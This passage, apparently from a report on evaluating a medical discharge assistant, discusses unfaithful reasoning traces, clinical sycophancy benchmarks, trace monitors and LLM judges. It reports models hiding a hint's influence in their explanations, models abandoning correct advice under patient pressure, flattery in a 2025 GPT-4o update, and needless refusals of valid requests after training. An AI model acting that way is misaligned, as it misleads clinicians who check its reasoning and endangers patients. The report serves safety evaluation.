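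Linzmayer and Elhadad cut reasoning traces short to find out how a hint can affect a model's answer without appearing in the trace. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence, attached each opening part to the same question with the hint removed, and had the model complete it 30 times. Half the completions reached the wrong answer once the model had about 35% of the trace if the hint was fabricated evidence, or about 72% if it was a bare assertion. The hint had therefore influenced sentences that never referred to it. It is less clear whether bare assertions act later, because they did not test ordinary traces for comparison, and a model may normally settle on its answer near the end.

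A product maker who rents a model often can't edit its reasoning trace. Afolabi and colleagues edited the question instead. They had each model quote the phrase in the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

Overlap among the stated reasons could explain that figure, even if most of them influenced the answer. A fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray all point to pneumonia, and a sound diagnosis should still hold if any one of them is removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting single steps gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers more often than they changed right answers to wrong ones, but each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly to begin with.

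This makes the share of steps that matter unsuitable for a limit. If that share fell from 10% to 5% between versions, the reasoning might have become less faithful, or the answers might have become more robust.

### Changing a detail about the patient

A third method compares the details that change a model's answer with the details that its explanations cite. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a language model to list the details in each question, such as symptoms and test results, and to rewrite the question with one detail removed. They collected 50 answers to each version of the question and calculated two figures for every detail:

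- its effect, which is how far the distribution of answers moves when the detail is removed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions)
- its citation rate, which is how often the explanations imply that the detail influenced the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the details with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite the details with the smallest.

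One question described a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked for the best long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned the detail with the largest effect:

| Detail | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
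| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A clinician who read those explanations would have looked for errors in the wrong place. This method can find such a gap without planting anything misleading, so it is useful for investigating a candidate.

The overall score would make a poor limit, though. On 30 medical questions, three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30. The 90% interval was 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a maker could not tell from results like these whether an update had made the explanations worse. A larger test would narrow the intervals, but the score is a correlation and would still not measure the size of the effects. A model whose advice changes greatly when an irrelevant detail changes could score the same as one whose advice hardly changes.

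### Which rate can carry a limit?

The hint test gives a count, but the maker still has to choose what to divide it by. In an invented example, the maker adds a misleading hint to 1,000 cases and tests both versions of the discharge assistant.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hint changes the answer | 120 | 20 |
| Explanation mentions the hint | 30 | 5 |
| Admission rate (share of changed answers that mention the hint) | 30/120 = 25% | 5/20 = 25% |
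| Silent influence (changed answers without a mention, as a share of all cases) | 90/1,000 = 9% | 15/1,000 = 1.5% |

The two versions have the same admission rate, although a hidden influence changes a sixth as many of version B's answers. Version B's rate also rests on only 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. If two of the five explanations that mentioned the hint had left it out, the rate would have dropped to 15%. Version B would then fail a minimum admission rate of 20% and version A would pass, even though version B's rate of silent influence would still be only 1.7%.

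This problem gets worse as models improve, because the less often hints change a version's answers, the fewer cases there are for calculating its admission rate. If hints never change its answers, the rate can't be calculated. The rate can also rise because a version has become easier to sway. If hints changed 400 of 1,000 answers and the explanations mentioned the hints in 200 of those 400 cases, the admission rate would be 50%, but silent influence would be 20%.

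Silent influence is therefore the rate to limit. Its denominator is the number of test cases, which the maker knows in advance, and a higher rate means more patients get wrong advice with no sign of why. The admission rate is still useful for working out why a failure happened.

Papers do not always make clear what a faithfulness score is divided by. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) scores only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of hint, and reported reasoning faithfulness of up to 84% for the open model QwQ-32B and 20% to 30% for GPT-4o. Its printed formula divides the number of changed answers that mention the hint by the number of all cases. If the scores follow that formula, hints must have changed QwQ-32B's answer in at least 84% of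 the cases behind its top score. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average, so the researchers may have divided by the number of changed answers instead.

The difference affects what their results mean. Hints that reminded the model of an earlier answer rarely changed its new answer, and average faithfulness with these hints was below 10%. Ji and colleagues treat this as a loss of transparency. If they did divide by all cases, the low score follows automatically from the small number of changed answers and is not evidence of concealment.

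A version that always mentions the hint has no silent influence, even if it gives 300 wrong answers. The maker therefore also needs to limit how often hints change the answer, whether or not the model mentions them. This limit matters most when the hint is the patient's own opinion, because yielding to that is sycophancy.

The maker also has to allow for the noise floor, which it measures here by running the cases twice without a hint. If chance alone moved five answers in 1,000 to the hinted option, it could account for a third of version B's 15 silent cases.

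### Influences that nobody inserted

A hint test detects only the influences that the tester thought to insert. Version B might ignore neighbours' opinions and still give worse advice to patients who mention that they live alone. If a version passes, the maker can claim that silent influence from the listed hints was below the limit, but not that the model's reasoning is faithful in general.

Some methods can test influences that were already in the message. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes looking for contradictions between a model's answers. A tester might ask whether drug X is safer than drug Y and, separately, whether Y is safer than X. If the model answers yes to both and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments can't be the whole explanation. The paper reports that models trained to reason at length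 are generally more faithful but still not entirely so. Removing details from the message, as Matton and colleagues did, also tests existing influences, but only those on the tester's list.

The maker can make the list more realistic by using the kinds of misleading information that patients give and records contain. As Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. For the discharge assistant, the hints might include an old diagnosis of muscle strain, a relative's reassurance or a paragraph from a withdrawn leaflet. The source of the hint also matters. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, a bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

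*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to notice a real symptom it had overlooked, and the trace might accurately describe how that symptom led to the answer. A safety limit can be set without settling this argument, because in the hint test wrong information made the advice worse and the reader had no way to see it.

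### When the supplier hides the reasoning

Suppliers of the leading models usually withhold the full reasoning trace, so the maker may get only a summary or the final reply. Ji and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of their faithfulness results because it often did not produce explicit reasoning when asked.

A limit based on the trace can therefore become useless when the model changes. Suppose version A's trace is open and mentions 90% of hints, while version B's trace is hidden and its replies mention 20%. The drop might come entirely from comparing a trace with replies, since the open models in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test also mentioned hints much less often in their replies than in their traces. A limit based on summaries of the trace has a similar weakness, because mentions of hints could disappear if the supplier changes how it summarises traces, even when the underlying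 reasoning is the same.

The maker should apply the limit to the text that patients or staff will see, and judge both versions of the model on that text. The hint test still works, because it needs only the visible explanation and the answers with and without the hint. Tests that cut or corrupt the trace are no longer possible.

Hidden traces also make it harder to catch silent influence in daily use. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read either a trace or a reply and estimate how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of uninfluenced answers, this monitor caught 46% of the influenced ones from gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% once its instructions described the typical signs. With replies alone, it never caught more than 32%. The 78% is probably optimistic, because they drew the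 signs from the same data.

Even a monitor that catches 78% of the replies swayed by misleading information might not be good enough for a hospital. If 100 replies in 10,000 were swayed, it would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 495 others.

### Checking the answer instead

Some developers may prefer to skip explanations and check the answers against evidence. A patient with a blood clot needs the right advice, whatever the model's reasons, and a clinician can compare that advice with a guideline without knowing how the model produced it. Patients may also be unable to use explanations to spot bad advice. When Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' replies to 30 real health questions, the physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

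*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians in an experiment gained more from a model's step-by-step reasoning than from a list of possible diagnoses. The reasoning apparently helped them judge whether the model was right. This benefit does not depend on reasoning faithfulness, because a radiologist can check a stated argument against the scan and reject it if it is wrong, even if the model reached its answer another way. The argument has to be specific enough to check, and its claims about the scan have to be true, which is closer to source faithfulness.

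For the discharge assistant, the limits on missed emergencies and on replies that contradict the leaflet should therefore come first. The tests for these limits can still miss a serious weakness if none of the cases contain misleading information. Version B might recognise all 600 emergencies but overlook a clot when the record contains an old diagnosis of muscle strain. Adding misleading information to some of the emergency cases would reveal this weakness from the answers alone. The maker could then count how many of the wrong replies gave the patient no hint that this information had caused the error.

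## Can sycophancy be bounded?

Misleading information can also come from the patient, who may repeat it when the assistant disagrees. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf is sure she has only pulled a muscle. The discharge assistant tells her it could be a clot and she should see a doctor today. She replies that she knows her own body. This gives the assistant no new information about her leg, but it now agrees that rest is probably enough. This is an example of clinical sycophancy, in which a model moves its medical advice towards what the user believes or wants, without evidence that would lead a good clinician to do the same.

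### Courtesy, preferences and corrections

A polite reply is not necessarily sycophantic. The assistant can say that the swelling must be worrying and still insist on a doctor's visit. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in conversation, tells its LLM judge (a language model that scores replies) to ignore warmth, empathy and helpfulness. The judge looks instead for replies that hide a fact, praise the user's judgment or declare a plan justified based only on the user's account.

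Patients also have preferences that the assistant should follow. If a patient would rather avoid strong painkillers, the assistant can suggest alternatives. If she refuses to go to hospital, it can accept her decision and tell her which signs should change her mind. It becomes sycophantic if it tells her that staying at home is safe just to please her.

Sometimes the patient is right and the model should change its advice, for example if she adds that a scan this morning found no clot. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) call a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy. They challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and found sycophancy in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of those changes were progressive, and only 15% of all cases went from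 right to wrong, so a maker who limited the overall rate would mostly be limiting corrections.

A model that accepts a correct objection may only be deferring to whoever insists. To find out, the developer also has to test it with wrong objections stated just as confidently.

### A request built on a false premise

One kind of test hides an error in the request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the advice makes no sense. The same group had earlier shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly.

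GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times. These models are old, so their rates are not good estimates for current ones. The design is still useful because it separates sycophancy from ignorance.

Tests that use only neutral questions can't bound sycophancy. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on 30 questions about gum disease and oral hygiene. No reply scored below the midpoint for accuracy. But the study reworded the misconceptions as neutral questions, so none of the prompts made a false claim. The results suggest that the systems can answer such questions accurately, but not that they would correct a patient who confidently states a misconception.

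The discharge assistant's maker could write each question in both forms. "Should I keep taking my blood thinner once the wound is dry?" tests the assistant's knowledge. "The wound is dry, so how do I dispose of my leftover blood thinners?" contains the dangerous assumption that the patient can stop taking them. If the assistant answers the first question correctly but answers the second by explaining how to throw the tablets away, it has gone along with a false premise that its own first answer contradicts.

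### Disagreement after a correct answer

In a second kind of test, the model gives a diagnosis and then faces a series of objections. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) includes only cases in which the model's first diagnosis is correct. The model fails if it gives a wrong diagnosis after any objection, even if it later returns to the correct one.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, put ten models through four rounds of objections. The first expressed mild confusion and the last openly doubted the AI. The questions were diagnostic case reports and yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Two successive Gemini models show how much the choice of test matters:

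| Share of original answers kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions, after one objection | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| Research questions, after four | 35.4% | 49.7% |
| Diagnoses, after one objection | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Diagnoses, after four | 91.9% | 81.3% |

After one objection, the two versions look much the same. After four, the newer one is clearly firmer on research questions and less firm on diagnoses. These figures include wrong answers that a model kept, and firmness is desirable only when the model is right.

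Other models abandoned their diagnoses much sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 56% of its diagnoses after the first objection, which only expressed confusion or asked for clarification. A patient who says "I'm a bit confused" usually wants a clearer explanation, so a test should include mild messages as well as hostile ones.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tests models in a setting closer to the discharge assistant's work. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, and a physician reviewed the safe advice for each. The patient first asks a question, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the fifth. GPT-5.4-Mini did best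 but still agreed at least once in half of its conversations. The models did worst when patients played down symptoms that needed care.

Most of the 20 were open models, many of them small, so the averages probably overstate the problem for leading products. The scoring was also strict, because a reply that supported the patient's belief counted as unsafe even if it included safe warnings.

Vague replies also need a rule. After the third message, unsafe agreement fell to 39.0%, but 46.3% of replies took no clear position. If the maker limited only unsafe agreement, this drop would count as progress. The maker should count a vague reply to an emergency as a failure, because the patient has still not been told to go to hospital.

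### A clinician's wrong suggestion

The wrong idea may also come from a professional, either in the conversation or in the record. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, pairing each of 500 consumer-health questions with a plausible false claim. The user said they were a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and made the false claim either in the opening message or after the model had answered correctly.

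| Models accepting the false claim | Layperson | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the opening message | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Claim after a correct answer | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The effect of claimed authority seems modest in this study. Linzmayer and Elhadad found a far larger effect for GPT-5.4 in their hint test, but they used multiple-choice questions from a different source and tested different models. A maker therefore can't use the rate from either study and has to measure the rate in its own product.

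Fabricated evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared. In the opening message, citing several invented sources raised acceptance of the false claim from 2.0% to 3.1%. After the model had answered, the same kind of evidence lowered acceptance from 8.7% to 5.7%. In the traces Ping and colleagues examined, models spent more of their reasoning on the user's evidence when it arrived later, which may explain the difference.

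The studies also disagree about how the timing of a false claim affects sycophancy. Ping and colleagues found sycophancy nearly three times as common when the claim came after an answer as when it came in the opening message, while Fanous and colleagues found it somewhat more common when the objection came first. The two studies used different models and counted different things. The maker should test both timings.

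The choice of questions mattered even more than the choice of model. Models accepted false claims about how common a disease is, or who is at risk of it, in 16.6% of trials, and false claims about treatment in 3.3%. A test with many questions about prevalence or risk would produce a high overall rate, even though a wrong prevalence figure rarely harms anyone. The test must use the same questions for both versions of the assistant, and questions about treatment and emergencies need their own limits.

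To test how a model handles a wrong suggestion in the record, the maker could insert a line such as "Dr Jones reviewed the leg: muscle strain" into an emergency case. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar test on health records, in which the strongest of five levels of pressure attributes the false claim to a doctor named in the record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 mostly resisted but occasionally gave in. However, each level used only ten records, and even a model that resisted all ten times could have a true failure rate of about 25%.

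### Why there must be two limits

Suppose the maker asks versions A and B of the discharge assistant 500 questions. A simulated patient replies to each answer, insisting on a wrong answer if the assistant was right and offering the right one if it was wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 450 | 470 |
| Abandons a right answer | 45/450 = 10% | 47/470 = 10% |
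| Accepts a right correction | 40/50 = 80% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Changes its answer at all | 85/500 = 17% | 62/500 = 12% |
| Right after the objection | 445 | 438 |

Version B now accepts only half of the corrections it should accept, and although it starts with 20 more right answers than version A, it ends with seven fewer. The usual measure of sycophancy, the share of right answers abandoned, doesn't detect this problem because it is 10% for both versions. If the maker counted every change of answer instead, version B would look less sycophantic than version A.

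A stubborn assistant can hurt patients as much as a sycophantic one. If the assistant recommends ibuprofen and the patient says she takes a blood thinner, it has to change its advice.

The maker needs to set two limits, for example "abandons at most 10% of right answers" and "accepts at least 75% of right corrections". Both are needed because an assistant that never changes its answer would meet the first limit, however strict, and one that always gives way would likewise meet the second. Version A meets both of these limits and version B fails the second.

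Much of the published testing covers only whether an assistant abandons a right answer when someone objects. The patient in *MedPRESS* is always wrong, so an assistant that ignored every objection would keep all its safe answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeats the *SycEval* test with newer models writing the objections and judging the replies, but it concentrates on changes from right to wrong.

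Kim and colleagues compared how often models dropped right and wrong answers. On the research questions, GPT-5 dropped 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones by the fourth objection. Nearly all the models showed the same pattern, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. But the objections did not always offer the correct answer, so a model that dropped a wrong answer may have moved to another wrong one.

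The second limit becomes harder to check as a model improves, because the model makes fewer errors for the patient to correct. Version B's 50% is based on 30 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The maker can get more cases by writing wrong answers in advance and placing them in the conversation as if the assistant had given them. Both versions are then tested on the same errors. A model might defend its own errors more firmly than inserted ones, so the maker should also report the results for the model's own errors.

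The first limit has a related problem, because it compares how often the two versions abandon right answers on different sets of questions. Version B may have barely got its 20 additional answers right, which would make it easier to talk out of them. Reporting the rate on questions both versions answered correctly would show whether this matters.

### Instructions and further training

The easiest remedy is a line in the system prompt, which a maker can add even if it rents its model. Joy and Farhan found that an instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% of replies to 43.9%. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply fell from 92.9% to 77.8%, and the instruction often delayed the first unsafe reply without preventing it.

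Chen and colleagues found a larger effect with their drug letters. They told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall how the brand and generic names were related. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. Llama3-8B also began to refuse, but in 33 of 50 cases it gave no correct explanation. A patient who gets an unexplained refusal still doesn't know that the two names refer to the same drug.

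Giving the model the right answer makes it less likely to accept false claims, but helps less after an objection. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the system prompt, as a product that searches a library would ideally do. Acceptance of false claims in the opening message fell from 3.7% to 1.3%, but acceptance after an objection fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. So even if the discharge assistant is given the correct leaflet, the maker still has to test how it responds to objections.

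Further training can greatly improve performance on the first limit. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with good refusals. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. Scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed.

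Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 20 legitimate requests, such as letters about real drug recalls. The trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the trained Llama3-8B with 12. They describe this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a clinical product, and 20 cases are too few to tell how common such refusals are. A maker that tested only the illogical requests would have missed these refusals, because the results on those requests were near-perfect.

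Each of these remedies is itself an update. If the maker adds "do not give in to patients" to the prompt after version B fails, the repaired candidate has to pass both limits again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows what can happen when a developer has no limit on sycophancy. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

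The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training tries to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

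Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests did cover questions about health and suicide, but the tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users.

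By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the old version and controlled the whole service. The maker of a discharge assistant would depend on its supplier to keep the old version and to restore it.

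User approval was a particularly poor safeguard here because it helped cause the problem. If patients prefer an assistant that tells them not to worry, version B could score higher on satisfaction because it has become more sycophantic. The maker can use satisfaction scores to judge whether replies are clear and kind, but a good score should not excuse a failure on either sycophancy limit.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users and promised to announce even subtle updates; it had not proactively announced this one.

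OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for a recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* then compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and added new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they cover general conversation, so a hospital can't assume that a low score means firm medical advice.

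### From short scripts to long conversations

Most of these tests use one to five scripted user messages, whereas a patient recovering at home might write to the assistant every day for two weeks. There are reasons to expect both better and worse results in real use.

Scripted conversations can exaggerate the problem. The patient in *MedPRESS* keeps objecting however good the previous reply was, while a real patient might accept the advice after the first message. The 75.7% rate after the fifth message therefore can't be read as the share of patients who would get unsafe advice. To estimate that share, the maker would need to know how often patients argue, and for how long.

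Longer conversations, however, give a model more chances to fail. If it had a 2% chance of abandoning a right answer at each objection, independently of the others, it would do so in about 8% of conversations with four objections and 33% of those with twenty. The chances are unlikely to be independent, and the results for the Gemini models show that a small difference after one objection can become a large one after four. A limit such as "abandons at most 10% of right answers" therefore means little unless it specifies the number of objections.

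A model that has given in to a user may also keep doing so. Fanous and colleagues found that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases. If the discharge assistant wrongly agrees on Monday that the patient's calf is only strained, it may rely on that mistake on Tuesday when she asks whether she can go for a run.

Long conversations can also make a model sycophantic even when the user never argues with it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes yielding to an objection from mirroring a user's unspoken wish for approval. If a patient has mentioned several times that she dreads hospitals, the assistant may soften its advice without her ever challenging it. OpenAI reported that memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

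The maker can test for sycophancy by placing the same emergency message at the start of a conversation and after ten days of ordinary exchanges, some of which mention the patient's fear of hospitals. If the assistant sends the patient to hospital only in the first case, the earlier messages have weakened its advice. The maker can use its own records to choose how long the tests run, so that if nearly all patients send fewer than 40 messages, the longest test has about 40. When a conversation runs longer than those tested, the maker could have the assistant start a fresh session that keeps the medical facts, or pass the patient to a nurse.

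## Can another language model do the scoring?

Every limit proposed so far depends on someone reading the assistant's replies and deciding whether they are safe. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but two correct replies about a swollen calf may share few words. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes a failed attempt to compare models' clinical advice with doctors' notes automatically. The doctors wrote briefly and used local abbreviations, so measures of shared wording missed answers that meant the same thing. Three clinicians had to score the advice by hand instead. Rating six models on seven criteria across ten cases required 420 scores from each clinician.

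The discharge assistant's test is much larger. If two physicians each read both versions' replies to 600 emergencies and 600 ordinary messages, they would make 4,800 readings, which would take 160 hours at two minutes each. That leaves out the long conversations needed to test for sycophancy, and the maker would have to repeat the work for every change to the prompt. An LLM judge could do this work far more quickly and cheaply.

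### Setting up a judge

The maker gives the judge the patient's message, the assistant's reply, the scoring criteria and often a reference answer. In their postoperative study, Prabha and colleagues used a fixed prompt, set the temperature to zero and required scores in a fixed, machine-readable format. Detailed instructions can make the scores more accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in health care, describes a judge whose average error on a scale of 0 to 3 was 1.20 with a basic prompt, 0.94 with examples marked by experts and 0.62 with scoring guidelines for the subject.

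The wording of the instructions can also change the result greatly. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited notes from three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. A language model proposed possible errors, and judges then decided which to confirm. The researchers ran the same judge on 1,295 of these possible errors with two different instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The 79.0% included every error it had confirmed under the first instruction.

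Neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 important errors that the strict process had rejected and thought all 13 were real, which suggests the strict instruction missed many real errors. For the discharge assistant, a limit of "at most 1% severe errors" means little until the maker has settled the judge's instructions.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) say in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a team should lock the judge's whole configuration before testing it, including the model version, prompts, criteria, any example answers, decoding settings and the rule for combining scores.

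### Checking the judge against several clinicians

Prabha and colleagues compared their judge with only one clinician, so they could not have told whether a disagreement meant that the judge was wrong or that the clinician was unusual. Clinicians often disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's opinion counted as correct.

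Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that several clinicians apply the judge's criteria to the same cases, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. The maker decides beforehand how to settle disagreements and keeps the original scores. The maker can then compare how the judge disagrees with the clinicians to how the clinicians disagree with each other.

How the maker handles a disagreement depends on the criterion. If two physicians differ on whether a reply tells the patient to go to hospital now, one has probably misread it, and a third can settle the matter. Whether a reply explains enough about wound care is partly a matter of opinion, so the maker can only check whether the judge's scores fall within the range of the clinicians' scores.

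The maker also has to check each criterion separately. In a single rating of overall quality, a judge's strengths could hide its weaknesses.

 

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, reports substantial agreement between its language model judge and physicians on safety and correctness, but weak agreement on whether answers followed guidelines. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

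### Where judges match clinicians

Some of the best evidence for judges comes from a task much like the discharge assistant's. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at two Mayo Clinic sites. The judge and the physicians chose the same category, out of four, for 93.1% of the exchanges. The judge also recognised about 90% of the replies that physicians had marked incorrect.

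Judges can do even better on a narrow question. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to simulated patients in emergency care. Two physicians and a panel of three judges rated 95 of the conversations, and the panel agreed with each physician about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94 to 0.96). The panel did less well at judging whether a model had refused properly, and labelled more replies as proper refusals than either physician did. It also recorded too few evasive replies, which the discharge assistant's maker should count as failures in an emergency.

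A language model judge may agree with a panel of experts more closely than another panel of experts does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models and a second panel of clinicians rescored cases that expert panels had already scored. On safety, the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.29 for the second human panel. The human panel rescored only 30 cases, so its figure is less certain.

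Judges don't get tired, but their verdicts can vary from run to run. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three runs of eight judge designs, the verdict on the same note was the same 93.2% of the time. The maker should measure this variation for its own judge, as it does for the assistant.

### How 95% agreement can hide every unsafe note

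Suppose clinicians read 100 notes and find five unsafe because they leave out an instruction to seek emergency care. Two judges then score the same notes. This example follows one that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes flagged | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity to unsafe notes | 0% | 100% |
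| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Judge 1 passes every note, so it is useless as a safety check, yet it agrees with the clinicians as often as Judge 2 does. It even scores slightly higher than Judge 2 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. The difference between the judges is clear from their sensitivity, the share of unsafe notes that each one flags.

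A language-model judge can rank answers much as physicians do and still score them too generously. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study by Gershon and colleagues of a decision-support system for children's medicine, in which judges agreed with physicians when scoring safety on a scale. When the prompt asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A poster by Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and Yitzhaki, probably from an earlier stage of the same work, covered 51 queries and concluded that judges' scores correlated reasonably with physicians', but correlation alone would not have revealed that the judges were too lenient.

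A judge with low sensitivity can pass a bad update. Suppose version B misses 18 emergencies in 600, three times the limit. A judge that catches a third of those failures and raises no false alarms would report six, and version B would pass.

The maker therefore needs a separate limit on the judge's sensitivity, such as "flags at least 95% of unsafe replies", and, as with escalation, another on false alarms. FDA sets no such threshold for judges, so the maker has to propose its own. The maker also needs many unsafe replies to test the judge on, because a judge that caught all five in the example could still miss nearly half of unsafe notes in the long run. It can collect failures from older models or write unsafe replies for the test, but should report results on these separately from results on ordinary replies.

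Using several judges doesn't remove the need for this check. In the children's medicine study, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the physicians. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that, on 50 answers, judges were more lenient than two independent clinicians about whether a model had expressed enough uncertainty.

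### Facts that are missing

Judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took notes they had checked against consultation transcripts and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They tested whether eight judge designs scored each flawed copy below the original, which guessing would achieve in 50% of pairs. With ties counted as half, the judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed.

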